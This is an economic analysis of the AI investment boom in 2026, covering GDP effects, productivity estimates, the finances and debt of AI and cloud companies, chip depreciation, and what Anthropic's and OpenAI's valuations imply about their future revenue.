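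Neither method can be exact, because the national accounts have no separate category for AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, point out that AI is spread across categories such as software, chips and research, and that the largest AI companies also run many other businesses. They describe chip design, cloud services and model development as mainly American activities, while factories abroad make and assemble most of the hardware.

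Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US growth. This figure can mislead on its own, because the subtraction only removes machines that statisticians had already counted as investment, so the imports didn't make the economy smaller. The newspaper also says buyers were hurrying to beat a tariff due on 4 December, so the quarter's imports may have been unusually high.

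Some of the domestic AI spending has replaced other projects, because some of the builders working on data centres would otherwise have been working on something else. Baker (October 2026) wrote in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in several parts of the country could not find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025. House building also shrank in the third quarter.

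### What falling share prices would do

If AI investment stopped, imports would fall too, so the direct effect on US GDP might be small. The larger risk is that share prices would fall and households would spend less. Research suggests that people cut their spending by about 2.6 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. Chinn's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (Econbrowser, 2026) applies this figure to the roughly $3 trillion that shareholders lost in the first week of November, and estimates that consumption would fall by about $80 billion, or under 0.4% of the $22.5 trillion that Americans spend in a year.

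In *Mysteries of the AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) considers a 30% fall in stock prices, which would erase about $24 trillion of wealth. He assumes the conventional estimate that consumers spend 3 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, whereas the economist Jason Furman thinks the figure has been nearer 1 cent since the pandemic.

| Spending cut per dollar lost | Shares lose $3 trillion | Shares lose $24 trillion |
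|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (Furman) | $30 billion | $240 billion |
| 2.6 cents (Chinn) | $78 billion | $624 billion |
| 3 cents (Baker) | $90 billion | $720 billion |

The values in the last column range from about 0.7% to 2.2% of GDP. Furman argues that consumption is not an especially high share of GDP, although share prices have soared. Baker suspects that people think of mortgage payments and house purchases as spending, while economists count much of that money as saving, so the usual figures may hide part of the effect. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, modelled falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 index of large US companies and projected substantial declines in consumption.

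Chinn doubts that weaker consumption alone would make GDP shrink, because consumption was growing at 2.5% a year. But he warns in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that a disorderly crash would also create uncertainty, which depresses spending further. The same post cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that rising share prices caused about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025. If that is right, part of recent GDP growth comes from what investors hope AI will earn, and it would disappear if they changed their minds, even if AI was doing as much work as before.

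### Estimating the gain task by task

Acemoglu, who called the forecasts of quick gains "exuberant", has made the best-known estimate of how much using AI should add to productivity. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. This relies on Hulten's theorem, a standard result that a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's size.

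Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. In his calculation, tasks exposed to AI account for 19.9% of GDP and using AI will be profitable for 23% of them, so AI affects about 4.6% of the economy (0.199 × 0.23). AI saves 27% of the labour cost of an affected task, and labour makes up 57% of the task's cost, so AI cuts the total cost of these tasks by about 15.4% (0.27 × 0.57). Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives the 0.7% gain.

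Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and changed three of the four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

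Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, almost ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Their biggest change is to exposure, which they take from a study that rates the abilities a job needs instead of its separate tasks. That study gives a share of tasks, so they have to assume that the share of GDP is similar. The estimate that 23% of exposed work is profitable to automate comes from an analysis of computer vision led by Svanberg, which used the prices of the time. The same analysis gives about 50% after ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year, which is in line with their recent decline. For the labour saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments. Aghion and Bunel added the GitHub Copilot trial, which showed a larger gain and which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow.

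I think the change to the 23% is the easiest to defend, because Acemoglu assumes that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. The 40% is harder because it relies on that one simple programming task. Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, using the lowest and highest inputs they consider reasonable.

All these inputs date from before AI agents could finish whole freelance projects. But even if AI did every one of Acemoglu's exposed tasks and saved all the labour, his formula would give a gain of only 0.199 × 0.57, or about 11% over ten years. A larger gain requires a longer list of exposed tasks, and people who expect AGI dispute the length of that list. Aghion and Bunel also leave out AI's help in producing new ideas, which could raise growth permanently, and the possibility that a few dominant companies will hold growth back.

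Other researchers using similar methods have produced widely varying estimates. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* summarises sector-by-sector estimates of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year in countries such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in countries such as Italy and Japan. A review cited by Haskel and Corrado found projections from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. After ten years, output per hour would be about 1% higher than without AI at the low end of that range and about 40% higher at the high end.

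### Gains the statistics may miss

Productivity may also look worse than it is while firms are learning to use a new technology. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) attribute this to investment that official statistics mostly leave out, such as training staff and redesigning procedures.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. In the year it adopts AI, ten of them stop their normal work to reorganise the business, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because statisticians count the same hours and fewer units but not the value of the reorganisation. Two years later, all 100 are back at their normal work and the new procedures let them make 115 units, so measured productivity is 28% above its low point. On a chart, the dip and later rise form a J shape. The later figures overstate the firm's productivity growth because they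 count the return on the reorganisation as output without counting the earlier work as an input.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson recalculated US figures to include this hidden investment in research, software and computer hardware. Their estimate of TFP was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 points a year between those dates. An understatement of that size today could hide all of the gain Acemoglu estimates but less than half of Aghion and Bunel's. In 2018 AI's effect on the figures was small but growing, and it may not have become as large as software's.

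GDP also leaves out benefits that people get for free. If a shop owner used to pay $120 for help with a letter to the tax office, and a free chatbot now writes one that is just as good, she is $120 better off but GDP may be $120 lower. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. Falling prices can therefore hide gains in national statistics, as they do in company accounts.

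The free benefits of generative AI are real, but GDP already excluded similar benefits from search engines, online maps and free video. AI makes growth look slower than it is only if free benefits are growing faster than they used to. These benefits also bring in no revenue for the companies that provide them, so they are better evidence that AI is useful than that its makers are worth their share prices.

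### A delayed gain or no gain

Disappointing productivity figures are consistent with the J-curve, so an optimist could excuse weak results for decades by pointing to the long delay before electricity raised productivity. A real delay should still leave evidence in the meantime, and several economists have looked for it in individual industries.

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should appear first in sectors where AI can do most of the work. *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, by Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, examines information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. Productivity in these three sectors has grown by 3.7% a year since the start of 2024, against 1.7% in the rest of the economy. They account for 16% of hours worked and 40% of the productivity gains. Overall productivity grew by 2.4% a year, so if AI explained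 these sectors' entire lead and had no effect elsewhere, it would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year.

That would match Aghion and Bunel's estimate, but it probably overstates AI's contribution. Soto and colleagues also found faster growth in highly exposed industries, but the trends had been fairly steady over time, so these industries may already have been growing faster. As in the Danish study of chatbot users, a fair test is whether the lead has grown.

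Davis tries to get round this problem by comparing countries. The same sectors are equally exposed in Europe, but Europeans use AI less. Use of Claude per working-age person is 3.69 times the world average in the United States and 1.85 times in the European Union. Across the EU, exposed sectors have not grown faster than others. Within Europe, they tend to do better in the countries that use Claude more, and the United States fits the same pattern. This is the best of the 2026 evidence that AI has begun to matter, though it is still a correlation. Countries with strong technology and finance industries may use more AI, and those industries may be growing faster for other reasons. The usage figures also cover only one company's product.

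Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed measured industries' actual adoption of AI instead of their exposure to it. In data up to mid-2025, industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 points a year faster. Adoption accounted for about 19% of the differences in productivity growth between industries, but less than 3% of the differences in how much they contributed to the national pickup since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, which uses far more AI. Productivity growth was also concentrated in a minority of the economy. The weakest industries, which make up about 64% of the economy, together added nothing.

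Following firms over time would give better evidence. If the J-curve account is right, productivity at firms that adopted AI early should fall first and recover first, so by 2028 or so they should be pulling ahead of similar firms that waited. If they are not, delay becomes a poor explanation for weak productivity growth. Soto and colleagues would also look for a widening gap between exposed and unexposed industries, and for capital spending accompanied by productivity gains. TFP will be a better guide than output per hour while firms are buying so many servers.

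AI's effect on productivity could take a long time to show up in national statistics. The December revision alone changed one quarter's growth rate by 1.3 percentage points, nearly twice the yearly effect that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI and almost twenty times the one Acemoglu expects. The total effect after ten years should be large enough to detect if it reaches Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%, but might never be distinguishable from zero if it is Acemoglu's 0.7%.

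## What AI companies earn and spend

National statistics may take years to show how much AI adds to output, but AI companies report their revenue to investors every quarter. Customers pay developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers rent compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which buy chips, mostly from Nvidia. In the third quarter of 2026, the profits were at the chipmakers' end of this chain.

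| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion (operating) |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted operating) |
| Amazon's cloud business | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion (operating) |
| Google's cloud business | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion (operating) |
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion (net) |

The cloud figures come from China National Radio's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Nvidia's revenue figure comes from Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026), and its profit figure from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct*. Nvidia's quarter ends in late October, a month after the others. Adding the rows would count some money twice, because when Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, both companies count the same dollar as revenue.

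Nvidia's sales were more than four times those of Anthropic and OpenAI combined, so payments to those two developers can't cover the cost of the chips. Cloud companies also use chips for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and revenue from those services pays for some of the chips. Investors, lenders and profits from older businesses pay for the rest.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Between those last two quarters, operating costs grew faster than revenue, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss. Anthropic mainly blames compute it bought at short notice, which costs much more than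 compute under its multi-year contracts. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, puts the charge at $5 billion.

Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding that charge and pay in shares, Anthropic reports an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion. But pay in shares is a normal cost of employing people, since staff would otherwise want more cash. Excluding only the donation charge gives a profit of about $1.4 billion.

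The net loss, $23.3 billion, is far larger and mostly comes from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 million and can swap the loan for a million shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $35, the investor's claim is worth $35 million, and accountants record the extra $25 million as a loss for the company. No cash leaves the company. Earlier shareholders do bear a cost, because they end up owning a smaller part of a more valuable business, but the recorded loss grows as investors value the company more highly.

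AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that an accounting adjustment of this kind made up $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, with operating costs of only $10.6 billion, so ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) was wrong to present the $80.7 billion lost in the first half as a sign of how much the company was spending.

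Anthropic's spending commitments are a better reason for concern. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. About $70 billion of that, roughly a year's revenue at the same pace, is due within 12 months. Google and Broadcom, which supply it with Google-designed chips, account for nearly a third of the total, and Deutscher reports deals worth more than $100 billion each with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of expected compute payments. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can pay next year's bills, but paying the later ones will require revenue to keep growing quickly.

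OpenAI loses much more on its operations. Its revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of sales, compared with about $1.50 in the second quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, notes that this adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Including it, the loss would be $13.5 billion. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) notes that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

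The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make for it, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a cloud company sells $100 of AI and keeps $30, the first method gives revenue of $100 and a cost of $30, and the second gives revenue of $70. Profit is the same either way, so the accounting may explain part of the gap in sales but doesn't explain the gap in losses.

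### The cloud companies' spending

The four companies that do most of the building spent $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to calculations from their accounts in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This year's total is expected to be nearly three times that of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

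| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

The companies define these measures slightly differently, and some of the cash they spent had little to do with data centres. Alphabet, for example, paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up an inventory of chips to sell. Over the past 12 months the four together still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Microsoft would have spent more if outside suppliers had delivered computing capacity on time.

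Negative free cash flow is normal during a big building programme, and demand for what these companies sell is growing fast. Cloud revenue grew 39% over the year at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. The rating agency S&P Global expects six large builders, including these four, to have negative free cash flow this year and next, and to recover by 2029.

### From profits to debt

Until recently these companies paid for data centres mostly out of their own profits. *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, predicted in January that the companies would need to borrow much more. It judged the risks to financial stability moderate, provided AI companies met high earnings expectations. The European Central Bank was more worried by November, when its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in its *Financial Stability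 Review* (2026) that share valuations rest on "very ambitious earnings expectations" while the companies keep adding debt. According to Croucher, the review found that free cash flow had turned negative this year for most of the largest US cloud companies, and that they increasingly borrow to cover the shortfall.

The US Federal Reserve found the same shift. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October this year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt now makes up about 31% of new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from under 6%.

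Much of the obligation does not count as debt. For example, a cloud company may sign a 15-year lease on a data centre that another company will build. The builder borrows against the promised rent, so the lenders depend on the cloud company to pay it. But under US accounting rules, the lease does not go on the cloud company's balance sheet until the building is in use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana uses a related arrangement, a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Blue Owl owned 80% of the venture, which kept the full debt off Meta's books.

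The ECB estimates that eight companies, including Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of such commitments in the second quarter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Using a different method, the Federal Reserve counted over $3 trillion at seven companies. These totals are less alarming than they sound because they are the most the companies could have to pay, with no discount for payments due many years from now. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, reconstructed the Federal Reserve's figure from company filings and found that most of it is the companies' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies make up about 4%.

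That means the companies have committed to pay for something they expect to use, but they must pay whether or not customers come. Big banks, life insurers and bond funds would share the losses if data-centre tenants could not pay. The ECB also thinks that lenders could lose money on too many data centres even if AI transforms the economy, as happened with fibre-optic cable around 2000. It acknowledges that the large cloud companies' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations.

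### What the spending has to earn

The ECB cites forecasts that capital spending by America's biggest technology companies could reach a cumulative $5.5 trillion by 2030. Those assets have to bring in enough money to replace themselves and pay investors for waiting. If they last n years and investors want a yearly return of r, the calculation is the same as for a loan repaid in equal instalments:

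yearly income needed = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With a cost of $5.5 trillion, a return of 10% and a life of six years, this is $5.5 trillion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁶), or about $1.26 trillion a year. Of that, $0.92 trillion a year repays the cost over six years, and the rest is the return. These figures exclude electricity and staff.

| Assets last | Income needed at a 5% return | Income needed at a 10% return |
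|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.02 trillion | $2.21 trillion |
| 6 years | $1.08 trillion | $1.26 trillion |
| 10 years | $0.71 trillion | $0.90 trillion |

A target of $1.26 trillion for AI revenue is too high for three reasons. First, not all of the spending is for AI. About a third of Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter was outside its cloud business, which also stores ordinary files and runs ordinary websites. Second, buildings last longer than chips. Alphabet says 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and 35% on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If that split held everywhere and data centres lasted 20 years, the companies would need about $1.05 trillion in income. Third, the spending is spread over several years. To cover the roughly $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026, the companies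 would need about $168 billion a year, and they would need the full amount only around 2030.

At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn $108 billion a year. The income needed is almost 12 times that, or nearly six times if only half the assets were for AI. This comparison leaves out AI sales by Google, Microsoft and others, and the extra advertising that AI brings Meta. But the $108 billion has to pay for salaries and research as well as compute.

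Their revenue would have to grow by 85% a year for four years to reach $1.26 trillion by late 2030. This is conceivable, since it grew about fivefold in the past year. But fast growth is easier from a small base, and Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

To meet the target entirely by replacing labour at a tenth of the wages, as in the earlier example, AI companies would need AI to do about $12.6 trillion of work a year, equal to almost 40% of US output. If they could charge half the wages, about $2.5 trillion would be enough. Investors therefore need either AI to do a great deal of work or competition to stay weak enough to keep prices high.

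### How fast chips lose value

The table shows that the life of the assets matters more than the return investors demand, and nobody yet knows how long AI chips stay useful. Assuming a longer life lowers depreciation, the yearly charge for a chip's cost, and so raises reported profit now. If 65% of this year's $730 billion goes on equipment, depreciation is about $79 billion a year over six years or about $158 billion a year over three, though the cash spent is the same.

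The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were assuming too long a life for their chips, and would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases better chips almost every year, and a new chip does more work for the same electricity. Nvidia replied that customers used its chips for the four to six years they assumed, and that a chip it released in 2020 was still heavily used. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

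Both sides can be right, because a chip can stay in use after losing most of its value. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 30 cents of electricity. If a new chip does four times the work and rents for $3, nobody will pay more than 75 cents an hour for the old one. Its owner will keep running it, because 75 cents still covers the electricity, but the income will have fallen by more than 60%. High use of old chips is therefore weak evidence for a six-year life. Rental prices are better evidence, but a shortage currently supports them. Anthropic's expensive short-notice compute shows how much some buyers will pay. If the planned data centres end the shortage, it will be clearer how much older chips are worth.

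Loans make this riskier. The ECB says the AI boom shares several features with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, including loans that outlast the equipment they paid for.

### Suppliers who invest in their own customers

Chip makers and cloud companies also invest in the developers that buy from them, an arrangement critics call circular financing. Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave. Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, which has committed to paying both of them very large sums for compute.

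Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit, and it owns a stake it values at $10 billion, but it has $4 billion less cash than it started with. The stake may be worth far more than $10 billion if the developer succeeds, but if the developer fails, the chip maker writes off the stake and has lost $4 billion overall.

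The ECB objects that such deals inflate the revenue both companies expect, because demand is "partly driven by that firm's own financing decisions". Outsiders then can't tell how many chips customers would buy with their own money. According to Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), the Federal Reserve says chip makers also often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies use as security for loans. If demand for chips fell, a chip maker would lose sales and have to pay out on guarantees at the same time. One Nvidia guarantee, for a data centre campus in Ohio, could cost up to $105 billion. However, Cape Fear Advisors notes that Nvidia pays only if a tenant defaults or becomes insolvent, and that the maximum shrinks over 20 years.

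The defence of these deals is that suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Carmakers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars, and the cars are still useful. Because compute is scarce, Nvidia could probably have sold the same chips to other buyers. Anthropic's $17 billion also comes from its customers, not from Nvidia. The last point is the strongest, but it applies to only part of the demand. Anthropic can pay for a lot of compute from sales, whereas OpenAI loses more than it earns and needs investors' money to keep buying. Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about supporting customers, which should make it easier to see how much demand remains without its help.

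Owning stakes in customers also distorts suppliers' profits. Alphabet and Amazon record gains when Anthropic's valuation rises, and such a rise also produced most of Anthropic's net loss. But Alphabet's net profit fell by about 25% in the third quarter, mainly because its shareholdings lost value.

### Why revenue is a poor measure of benefit

In the bookkeeping example, the AI company's revenue was a sixth of the value of the work its AI saved. Falling prices can widen that gap. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Existing Claude customers got the same work for less, so their benefit did not fall with the revenue.

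Revenue can also be much higher than the benefit to customers. A company that spends $1 million testing an AI tool and then abandons it adds as much to the developer's sales as one that spends $1 million and saves $10 million. Managers may buy AI because their competitors have, or because investors ask about it. Most firms in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI, but few had seen any effect on productivity. Some of the firms that saw no effect were using free tools or had only just started, but others were probably paying for AI that brought them little benefit.

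Repeat purchases are better evidence of a tool's value than first purchases, because customers know more about a tool after using it for a year. More than nine-tenths of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was spending that did not exist a year earlier, so customers have yet to decide whether to keep most of it in their next annual budget.

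## What share prices imply about future earnings

Investors in AI companies are mostly paying for revenue that does not exist yet. Until November 2026 it was hard to estimate how much revenue they expected, because the main developers were private and outsiders saw only the prices of occasional funding rounds. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so anyone can work out roughly what the company has to earn to justify its share price.

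### The prices

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and trading began on 19 November. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that this valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Strong demand let Anthropic price the shares above the $70–78 it had first suggested and sell 980 million of them instead of 825 million. It raised about $79 billion, more than any other IPO.

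The price has been unstable since then. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They closed below $83 on 25 November, then rose by nearly half in six trading days to $121.04 on 3 December. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) puts the company's value that day at $1.58 trillion, but this is based on fewer shares than the IPO valuation. Using the IPO's share count, the value was about $2.2 trillion.

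Anthropic's IPO covered only about one in twenty of its shares. Employees and early investors usually have to wait months before they can sell, so a small group of buyers and sellers currently sets the price of the whole company. Some of the buying has little to do with Anthropic's prospects. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index will have to buy the shares when Anthropic joins it on 21 December. Seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, which supply Anthropic with chips, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the IPO price.

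OpenAI is still private. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and by September it was seeking $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that it cut this to $1.25 trillion in October after some investors resisted. By early December it was struggling to complete even a smaller round of $20 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) adds that its annualised revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months, about 20% lower than the company had expected. The $1.25 trillion is therefore an asking price, and nobody yet knows whether enough investors will pay it.

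Investors often compare prices using the price-earnings ratio, a company's valuation divided by its yearly profit. The ratio is meaningless for companies without a profit, so investors often divide by revenue instead. The yearly figures in the table are each company's latest quarterly figures multiplied by four.

| Company | Valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue | Valuation ÷ profit |
|---|---|---|---|
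| Anthropic, at its IPO price | $1.5 trillion | 22 | no profit |
| OpenAI, at its target | $1.25 trillion | 31 | no profit |
| Nvidia, 19 November | $3.6 trillion | 8 | 14 |

Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio of 14 looks low for a company whose revenue doubled in a year, because the long-run average for large US companies is in the mid to high teens. If investors want a 10% annual return and profit grows steadily forever, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between 10% and the growth rate. A ratio of 14 then implies growth of only about 3% a year, so investors evidently doubt that Nvidia can keep earning what it earns now. If AI spending is unsustainable, the inflated figure is Nvidia's current profit rather than its price-to-earnings ratio.

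The best-known measure for the whole market is the economist Robert Shiller's, which divides share prices by the average profit of the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. For large US companies it was about 40 in late 2025, compared with a long-run average of about 17, and it had previously been that high only around 2000. Because a ten-year average lags behind a rapid rise in profits, the measure overstates how expensive shares are if the new profits last. If they don't, it is a better guide than the ordinary ratio, which uses a single year's profit.

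### The November sell-off

AI shares fell sharply before and just after Anthropic's IPO. Between 6 October and 20 November, the S&P 500 lost 11.6%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and Nvidia 47.5% (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

Commentators offered several causes. Yields on ten-year US government bonds were near 5% and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates. Lenders were becoming more cautious about data centres. Voters in the midterm elections backed moratoriums on building them, and politicians of both parties wanted tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang left as chief executive over a personal scandal, and Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting.

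The bearish reading is that AI had looked affordable only because money was cheap. Croucher sees the sell-off as a judgment of how companies finance AI, not of the technology. A higher required return can reduce share prices a lot. In the earlier example, a profit that starts at $100 a year and grows by 5% a year was worth $2,000 to investors who wanted a 10% return. If they want 11%, it is worth $1,667, or 17% less. A rise of one percentage point in the return investors demand could therefore account for a fall as large as the Nasdaq's, even if nobody changed their forecast of AI profits.

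The bullish reading is that investors panicked. Nvidia had just reported record sales and raised its forecast for 2027. The technology analyst Dan Ives told clients that selling was "the wrong move". Yardeni (2026) argued in *Tug-of-War* that the economy's fundamentals did not justify so large a fall. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November and share prices jumped. By 1 December the S&P 500 had gained 7.1% from its low and was about 5% below its record.

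The rebound supports the bulls' claim that part of the fall was about Nvidia's management, but it doesn't settle whether AI shares were too expensive before the fall. Nvidia fell another 8% on 4 December, after Huang's public Senate hearing and news of OpenAI's flat revenue.

Anthropic's shares rose by nearly half over six trading days in which it published no new accounts. Its fundamental value is unlikely to have changed that much in that time, so the price at the start or the end, or both, was probably far from it. A calculation based on any single day's price needs a wide margin of error.

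### Working backwards from $1.5 trillion

Suppose someone bought Anthropic shares at the IPO price and wants a return of 10% a year, roughly what US shares have earned over the long run. The company pays no dividend, so the whole return has to come from a higher share price. If she sells after ten years, the calculation has three steps:

1. The company must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.10¹⁰, or about $3.9 trillion, in 2036.
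2. If investors then pay 20 times yearly profit, as they might for a large company that is still growing, profit must be about $195 billion.
3. If the company keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, revenue must be about $650 billion.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so revenue would have to rise nearly tenfold. That would take ten years of 25% annual growth. Few large companies have managed this, but Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the past year.

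The required revenue is small compared with what employers pay people. US output is about $32.5 trillion a year. If workers across the economy receive the same share of output as those in nonfarm businesses, about 53%, total US pay including benefits is roughly $17 trillion, and the required $650 billion is less than 4% of that. If pay grows 4% a year, it would reach about $25 trillion by 2036, and the share would be under 3%. Anthropic also sells abroad, so the relevant wage bill is much larger.

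The IPO price therefore does not require AI to replace most human labour. The same revenue could come from tools that people use in their jobs, at about $110 a month from each of 500 million workers worldwide. That is plausible for software that saves an office worker several hours a week.

But AI could replace work worth more than the revenue it earns. If Anthropic earned all its revenue by replacing workers, and competition held its prices to half of those workers' wages, $650 billion in revenue would mean replacing $1.3 trillion in wages. If prices were a tenth of wages, it would mean replacing $6.5 trillion, more than a quarter of US pay in 2036.

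Investors are also betting on companies other than Anthropic. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion needs about $540 billion of yearly revenue, so the two companies together would need about $1.2 trillion. For a rough comparison, Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.7% over ten years. If the US economy grows by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, 0.7% of its output in 2036 will be about $340 billion. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the same gain everywhere would be worth about $1.35 trillion. The two companies would have to collect nearly nine-tenths of that, leaving only about a tenth for customers and for rivals such as Google.

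If the gain is 6.8%, as Aghion and Bunel estimate, the two companies would need only about a tenth of the benefit. Both valuations can be reasonable on that estimate, but someone who accepts Acemoglu's figure should expect at least one to be too high. Acemoglu's method leaves out entirely new products, which could bring in revenue without replacing anyone's work.

### Changing the assumptions

Each of the three steps rests on a guess. The table changes one assumption at a time and then all three together.

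| Assumption | Revenue needed in 2036 | Multiple of today's revenue | Share of today's US pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (10% return, 20 times profit, 30% margin) | $650 billion | 10 | 4% |
| Investors accept 7% a year | $490 billion | 7 | 3% |
| Investors want 15% a year | $1,010 billion | 15 | 6% |
| Shares sell at 30 times profit | $430 billion | 6 | 3% |
| Shares sell at 15 times profit | $860 billion | 13 | 5% |
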